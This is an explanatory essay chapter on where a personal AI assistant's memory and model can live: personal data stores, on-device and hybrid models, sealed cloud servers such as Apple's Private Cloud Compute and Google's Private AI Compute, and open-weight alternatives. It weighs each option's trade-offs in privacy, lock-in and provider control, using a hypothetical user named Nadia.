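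Minimal disclosure is the only one of these protections that doesn't depend on the recipient's honesty, because a company can't keep what it never received. A planner that gets only the category "golf" has no list of web pages to copy. But useful information often reveals something else. A request for halal meals suggests the user's religion, and several requests for gentle paths may suggest a bad knee. Disguising names, as Charlie does, makes it harder to link a request to a person, but it can't hide a fact the answer depends on.

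Copying does much less damage to Nadia's ability to leave. She still has the complete record in her own store, so she can connect it to a rival without losing anything her old provider copied. An outside store therefore protects against lock-in better than against steering, because a provider could still use its copy to steer her while she stayed.

### Who runs the store

Most people won't want to maintain a server, so the Solid panel expects them to choose a host they trust, such as a bank or an existing storage company. That host would hold a fuller record than any one assistant does. A bank that also stored Nadia's conversations about her debts might learn more than she wants it to know.

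The company hosting the data could also be sold. In October 2022, the Sydney firm World Data Exchange (2022) announced that it had bought digi.me, a British company offering personal data stores.

Hosts can also decide which assistants have access. The panel described managed systems in which the host keeps a list of approved apps. The list can keep out fraudulent apps, but it also gives the host a power like the one Google has over rival assistants on Android. A host could charge assistants for access, or favour one that it owned. Solid's backers plan to introduce certificates for trustworthy apps, which hosts could rely on instead of making their own lists, but whoever issued the certificates would then need oversight.

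The router gives its operator a less obvious kind of power because it selects which entries are relevant. An operator could leave out the note that Nadia prefers small guesthouses to make a hotel chain's offer look like the best match. She could find the omission in the log only if she knew which entries the router should have sent.

The Next Web's article warns that start-ups offering memory services can recreate lock-in, because a user who leaves ChatGPT's store may end up locked into the start-up's. One response is *me.md*, an open format for files that describe a person. It is based on the view that a memory doesn't belong to the person if one product alone defines, stores and interprets it. With plain files in an open format, Nadia could move to another host much as she might move a website. A store operator would then have less power over her than today's providers do, but only if other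 hosts existed and the old one deleted its copy.

The Stanford report describes a worse outcome, in which a few leading AI companies run the stores themselves. Switching would then become harder, and schools and clinics could have to rent access to information about their own pupils and patients.

Encryption would prevent a host from reading files it only stores. But the router has to read the entries to choose between them, so it needs to run on Nadia's own device or, as *MemTrust* (2026) proposes, on hardware the operator can't look inside.

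## On-device models and sealed servers

Like the router, the model that plans Nadia's dinners has to read her entries. Keeping the memory on her laptop therefore doesn't stop a provider from seeing what she sends if the model runs on the provider's servers.

Ordinary encryption doesn't solve this. As Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), it protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a prompt is readable text in a computer's memory while a model processes it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that it couldn't yet handle large language models. A later audit, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), says such methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern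 AI model with them takes millions to billions of times more computation. So some machine has to hold Nadia's notes as plain text, and it matters whose machine it is.

### Four places to run the model

Nadia could run everything on her phone or laptop, or run a small model there that sends selected facts to a larger one in the cloud. She could use a sealed server, which its operator has built so that even the operator can't read the data passing through it. Or she could run an open-weight model on hardware rented from a cloud company, perhaps through a small firm that arranges the rental.

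| Design | Who can read the profile | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the device | The user, and anyone who can unlock the device | The maker of the operating system, if the model is built in; the user, if she installed an open-weight model |
| Local model with a larger cloud model | The user; the cloud provider reads what the device sends | The cloud provider changes the larger model |
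| Sealed server | Only the user, if the seal holds | The operator |
| Open-weight model on rented hardware | The user and whoever runs the server, unless it is sealed | Whoever rents the hardware |

The last column matters because a company can impose a rule like the one that sent Ravi to a counsellor without reading anyone's profile.

### What phones and laptops can run

Google's built-in Android model, Gemini Nano, was available on more than 140 million devices by April, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). The next version, Gemini Nano 4, is up to four times as fast and uses up to 60% less battery. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes two variants, one built for speed and one for better answers.

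Apple's 2026 range includes two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and a larger one with 20 billion that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says the larger one runs on Macs and on the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air. Some laptops can run bigger models. Nuñez reports in *Your files stay put* (2026) that the AI company Perplexity offers Mac users a choice of three models, including a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters.

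Size is the main constraint on running models on a device. Developers often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte. A model with 3 billion parameters then takes up 1.5 gigabytes, one with 20 billion takes 10, and one with 35 billion takes 17.5. A model with a trillion parameters, a size some open-weight models have reached, would need 500 gigabytes. Using only a few parameters at a time saves computation, but the device still has to store the rest.

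The small gap between open-weight and closed models is a poor guide to how well models on phones perform. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. Both figures describe the best open-weight models, which are typically far too large for a phone. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but most people don't have a computer that can run one this large. The comparisons also use general benchmarks, which don't measure how well a model uses someone's memories.

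Direct comparisons of phone-sized models with the best cloud models on personal memory are hard to find. Liu and colleagues found that five past records help about as much as a longer history, which suggests that a phone doesn't need to process years of chats to plan a vegetarian dinner. But small models may use personal information less carefully. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' tests, three small models sometimes relied on stereotypes.

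I suspect a good phone model could find Nadia's notes, write a shopping list and draft a short message almost as well as a cloud model could. It would probably do worse at planning a walking holiday that involves comparing dozens of routes and hotels. A fair test would give both models the same stored memories and requests, then ask users which answers they preferred without telling them which model wrote each one.

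Searching a long record can also be slow on a small device. *Sensitive Data Stays on Device for AI Analysis* (gHale, 2026) describes MemLLM, a system from the Korean university KAIST that does part of the work inside the drive that stores the data. It is still in development.

### Splitting a task between device and cloud

Perplexity's agent, Computer, has divided tasks between the cloud and the user's Mac since September 2026. A large cloud model breaks each task into parts, handles the web research, planning and difficult reasoning, and passes anything involving private files to a smaller model on the Mac. Before the Mac sends anything back, a program called the Privacy Gate checks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it finds any, the user chooses whether to share them or run that part of the task on the Mac.

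In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer updated a brief using privileged files on a Mac while the cloud model searched public case law. Perplexity says that only anonymised legal questions left the machine.

This division suits a lawyer with a folder of confidential files better than it suits Nadia. The gate would probably catch her partner's name, but it might let through "avoid steep descents because of a bad left knee", which identifies nobody. Perplexity would presumably know which account the request came from, so even a sentence without a name could add to a profile of her. Business administrators can audit what leaves each device. Nuñez notes that some questions about the use of consumers' data in training were still open.

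The most ambitious plan for moving personal AI onto users' devices is *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). The name combines "companion" and "body". A combodied agent would track a person's health, behaviour and mood using sensors and long-term memory, predict how they might respond to different kinds of help, and decide whether to step in. If an older person missed a dose of medicine, for example, the agent would first try to work out whether they had forgotten or refused it.

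Ding and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, a cloud model does most of the work and the device is little more than a screen and a set of sensors. In the second, the device shares the work with the cloud. To reach this stage, the device must hold the authoritative copy of the sensitive memory, decide what to disclose, record what it sends, and review the cloud's answers before they change the memory or trigger an important action. Running a small model locally isn't enough. In the third stage, the device interprets the user's requests itself and uses the cloud only when it lacks the knowledge or computing power.

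By that standard, Perplexity's product looks only partly like the second stage, because a cloud model directs the work and the Mac carries out the parts it receives.

*Combodied Agents* describes a design that has not been deployed, and it acknowledges several risks. A summary that seems safe to send may reveal someone's health or routines. The device and the cloud may hold conflicting versions of the same fact. An update to the provider's cloud model could also change how it interprets the same summary. The paper proposes comparing hybrid systems with cloud-only and local-only ones, to see how much personal detail a device can withhold before the answers get worse. The same comparison would be useful for much simpler assistants.

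### How a sealed server handles a request

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its devices. Suppose Nadia asks her iPhone to plan a holiday using her notes, and the phone needs the larger model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The phone attaches a single-use code, which proves that the request is legitimate without revealing whose it is. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
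2. Apple's system offers the phone a small group of available servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't direct Nadia to a server that someone has tampered with.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation, a signed proof of which software the server is running. The proof contains a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software. The phone accepts only servers whose fingerprints match a release in a public log.
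4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
5. One server decrypts the request, the model reads Nadia's notes as ordinary text, and the server returns the plan.
6. The server deletes the data. It also replaces the key to its storage at every restart without saving the old one, so nobody can read anything left behind.

Step 2 also limits the damage from a single compromised server. If Apple had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them, the compromised server could decrypt about 2% of requests, and an attacker couldn't choose which users they came from.

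Apple left out the tools engineers normally use to log in to a server remotely, and allows only specified, audited records to leave the server. An engineer fixing an outage therefore couldn't copy Nadia's request, even by accident.

Outsiders can inspect the system. Apple promises to publish every version of the software it uses, provides tools for studying it on a Mac, and pays researchers who find important flaws. Each version's fingerprint is recorded in a log and can't be removed without detection, so Apple could not later deny having run that version. But the software can be published up to 90 days after its fingerprint, so a phone may send data to a version that no outsider has examined.

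### The trust that remains

Attestation proves which software is running, as long as the chip that signs the proof is trustworthy, but it can't prove that the software has no bugs. Anderson and colleagues audited Google's equivalent system, Private AI Compute, for the security firm NCC Group. They point out that whoever designs the hardware could always build in a hidden way to extract data. This applies to Google, which designs the chips that run its models.

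They concluded that Google had done well at protecting users from rogue employees, and that data would stay protected unless Google, "as a whole organization", decided otherwise. A central Google system certifies which servers are genuine. If Google made it certify an altered server, that server could send copies of users' data elsewhere.

Google commissioned the audit, which took 100 days of work. The auditors found a timing weakness that could reveal who had sent a request under particular conditions, but rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that the number of people using the system at once makes such an attack difficult. The audit didn't cover the phone apps or the underlying platform built on AMD's chips, so it doesn't show that the whole route from Nadia's screen to the model is secure.

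At first, outsiders had less to inspect at Google than at Apple. Google published fingerprints of its server software and promised more access later (Google, *Private AI Compute in the cloud*, 2025). By September 2026 it had also published a tamper-proof record of the software and a further audit, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Apple's system now depends on more companies. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using NVIDIA chips. For any component that could leak data, Apple requires proof based on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest manufacturer shouldn't be able to fake the proof. Apple didn't have all the protections in place when the preview began and planned to phase them in over the summer.

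Even a perfectly sealed server leaves its operator in control of the answers. Apple says it keeps complete control over the software. In Google's system, every answer passes through a filter that checks it against Google's policies.

Sealing also makes one kind of steering harder to detect. A provider that can't read Nadia's requests can't build an advertising profile from them, but it could still train its model to favour a certain hotel chain whenever a user's notes mention a bad knee. Only Nadia would see the answer, and researchers who inspected the software could miss a preference encoded in the model's billions of parameters.

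### Giving a sealed server a memory

Private AI Compute used to erase everything at the end of each task, so any lasting memory had to be kept elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a way to store it on the servers instead. Each user would have an encrypted store, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When a model needed the memory, a sealed part of the server would decrypt it temporarily, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt it again. Pogorelec reports that Google's examples, such as starting a task on smart glasses and finishing it on a laptop, illustrate what the design could do and aren't available features.

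If this works as planned, Google would store Nadia's profile without being able to read it, which would separate two parts of the argument's second premise. She would still need a way to inspect the profile and to export it in a form other assistants could use. Without these, she would have better privacy but could be just as locked in as before.

### Open-weight models as an exit

A user whose computer is too old for a good local model can rent a better one. The company sol pbc makes solstone, an app that keeps a "journal" of a person's life on their own device, where a free local model reads it by default. Since October 2026, users have also been able to send pieces of work to the same generation of model on sealed hardware in Microsoft's cloud, for $9.99 a month or $96 a year, as jer and extro explain in *confidential processing is open to everyone* (2026).

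Before sending anything, the app checks signed evidence from the processor, the graphics chip and the software. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the expected values are built into the open-source app, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version. If a check fails, the app sends nothing. This is the company's own account, and as of October nobody outside the company had rebuilt the server software to confirm that it matched the published code.

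The main advantage over Apple's or Google's servers is that users can take the model as well as the memory when they leave. If sol pbc raised its price or closed, Nadia could buy a newer laptop to run the model, or find another host. A downloaded model doesn't change unless someone replaces it, which protects her from new rules. But she would have to replace it herself from time to time or accept that it was falling behind newer models.

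When journalists asked about running a Chinese model on American companies' computers, Perplexity's Jon Staff replied that the data never leaves the machine. That is a good answer to a worry about spying, but the model still has the values its makers trained into it.

### Costs, lost phones and leaks

Privacy of this kind often costs money. Perplexity doesn't charge for work done on a user's Mac, but the user has to buy one. Apple's best on-device model needs a recent, expensive phone. Solstone's hosted model costs more than Zou's survey suggests people would pay to avoid sponsored answers, although it offers more than just their absence. People with little money may be left with free assistants that store their profiles and show them ads.

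A profile kept on one phone is also easy to lose. If Nadia left her phone on a train, she could recover her three years of notes only from a backup. Encryption would keep the backup private, but she would have to store the key somewhere other than the phone. A company could make recovery easier by keeping a spare key, but it could then open the backup. Users of Google's planned memory might also lose it if they lost every device holding the keys.

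Ding and colleagues add that a user's devices may fall out of sync and that people share devices. A correction Nadia made on her laptop might never reach her phone, and someone who lives with her and knows her passcode could read everything. For some users, a partner is a greater danger than a technology company. These problems would be more serious with a combodied agent, because its record could include heart rate, movements and sleep.

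Connected tools can leak information wherever the model runs. If a model on Nadia's phone searches the web for "vegetarian hotels near flat walks, no peanuts", the search company learns about her diet, someone's allergy and perhaps her knee. A booking site learns her name as well. A local model with an email tool might also give away stored details, as Gemini did in Jarin and colleagues' tests. The best precaution is to limit what each tool can receive and have the user approve anything sensitive, though frequent approval requests are tiresome.

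### Who controls the operating system

On most phones, the company that makes the operating system also supplies the built-in model. According to the software agency NineTwoThree, Gemini Nano runs inside an Android system service, and Google updates it through the Play store's system updates. Google could therefore change how the model behaves on millions of phones without receiving any data from them. Updates also fix security flaws, so refusing them all would be a poor defence against such changes.

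Installing an open-weight model avoids this, but the operating system still controls the model's access to the screen, the files and the microphone. The system's maker can decide what other companies' assistants may do, except where a rule such as the EU's order on Android limits this. Even then, Nadia would have to trust Google not to misuse its own access. She already has to trust it with her messages and photos, but an assistant's profile would bring much of that information together in one place.
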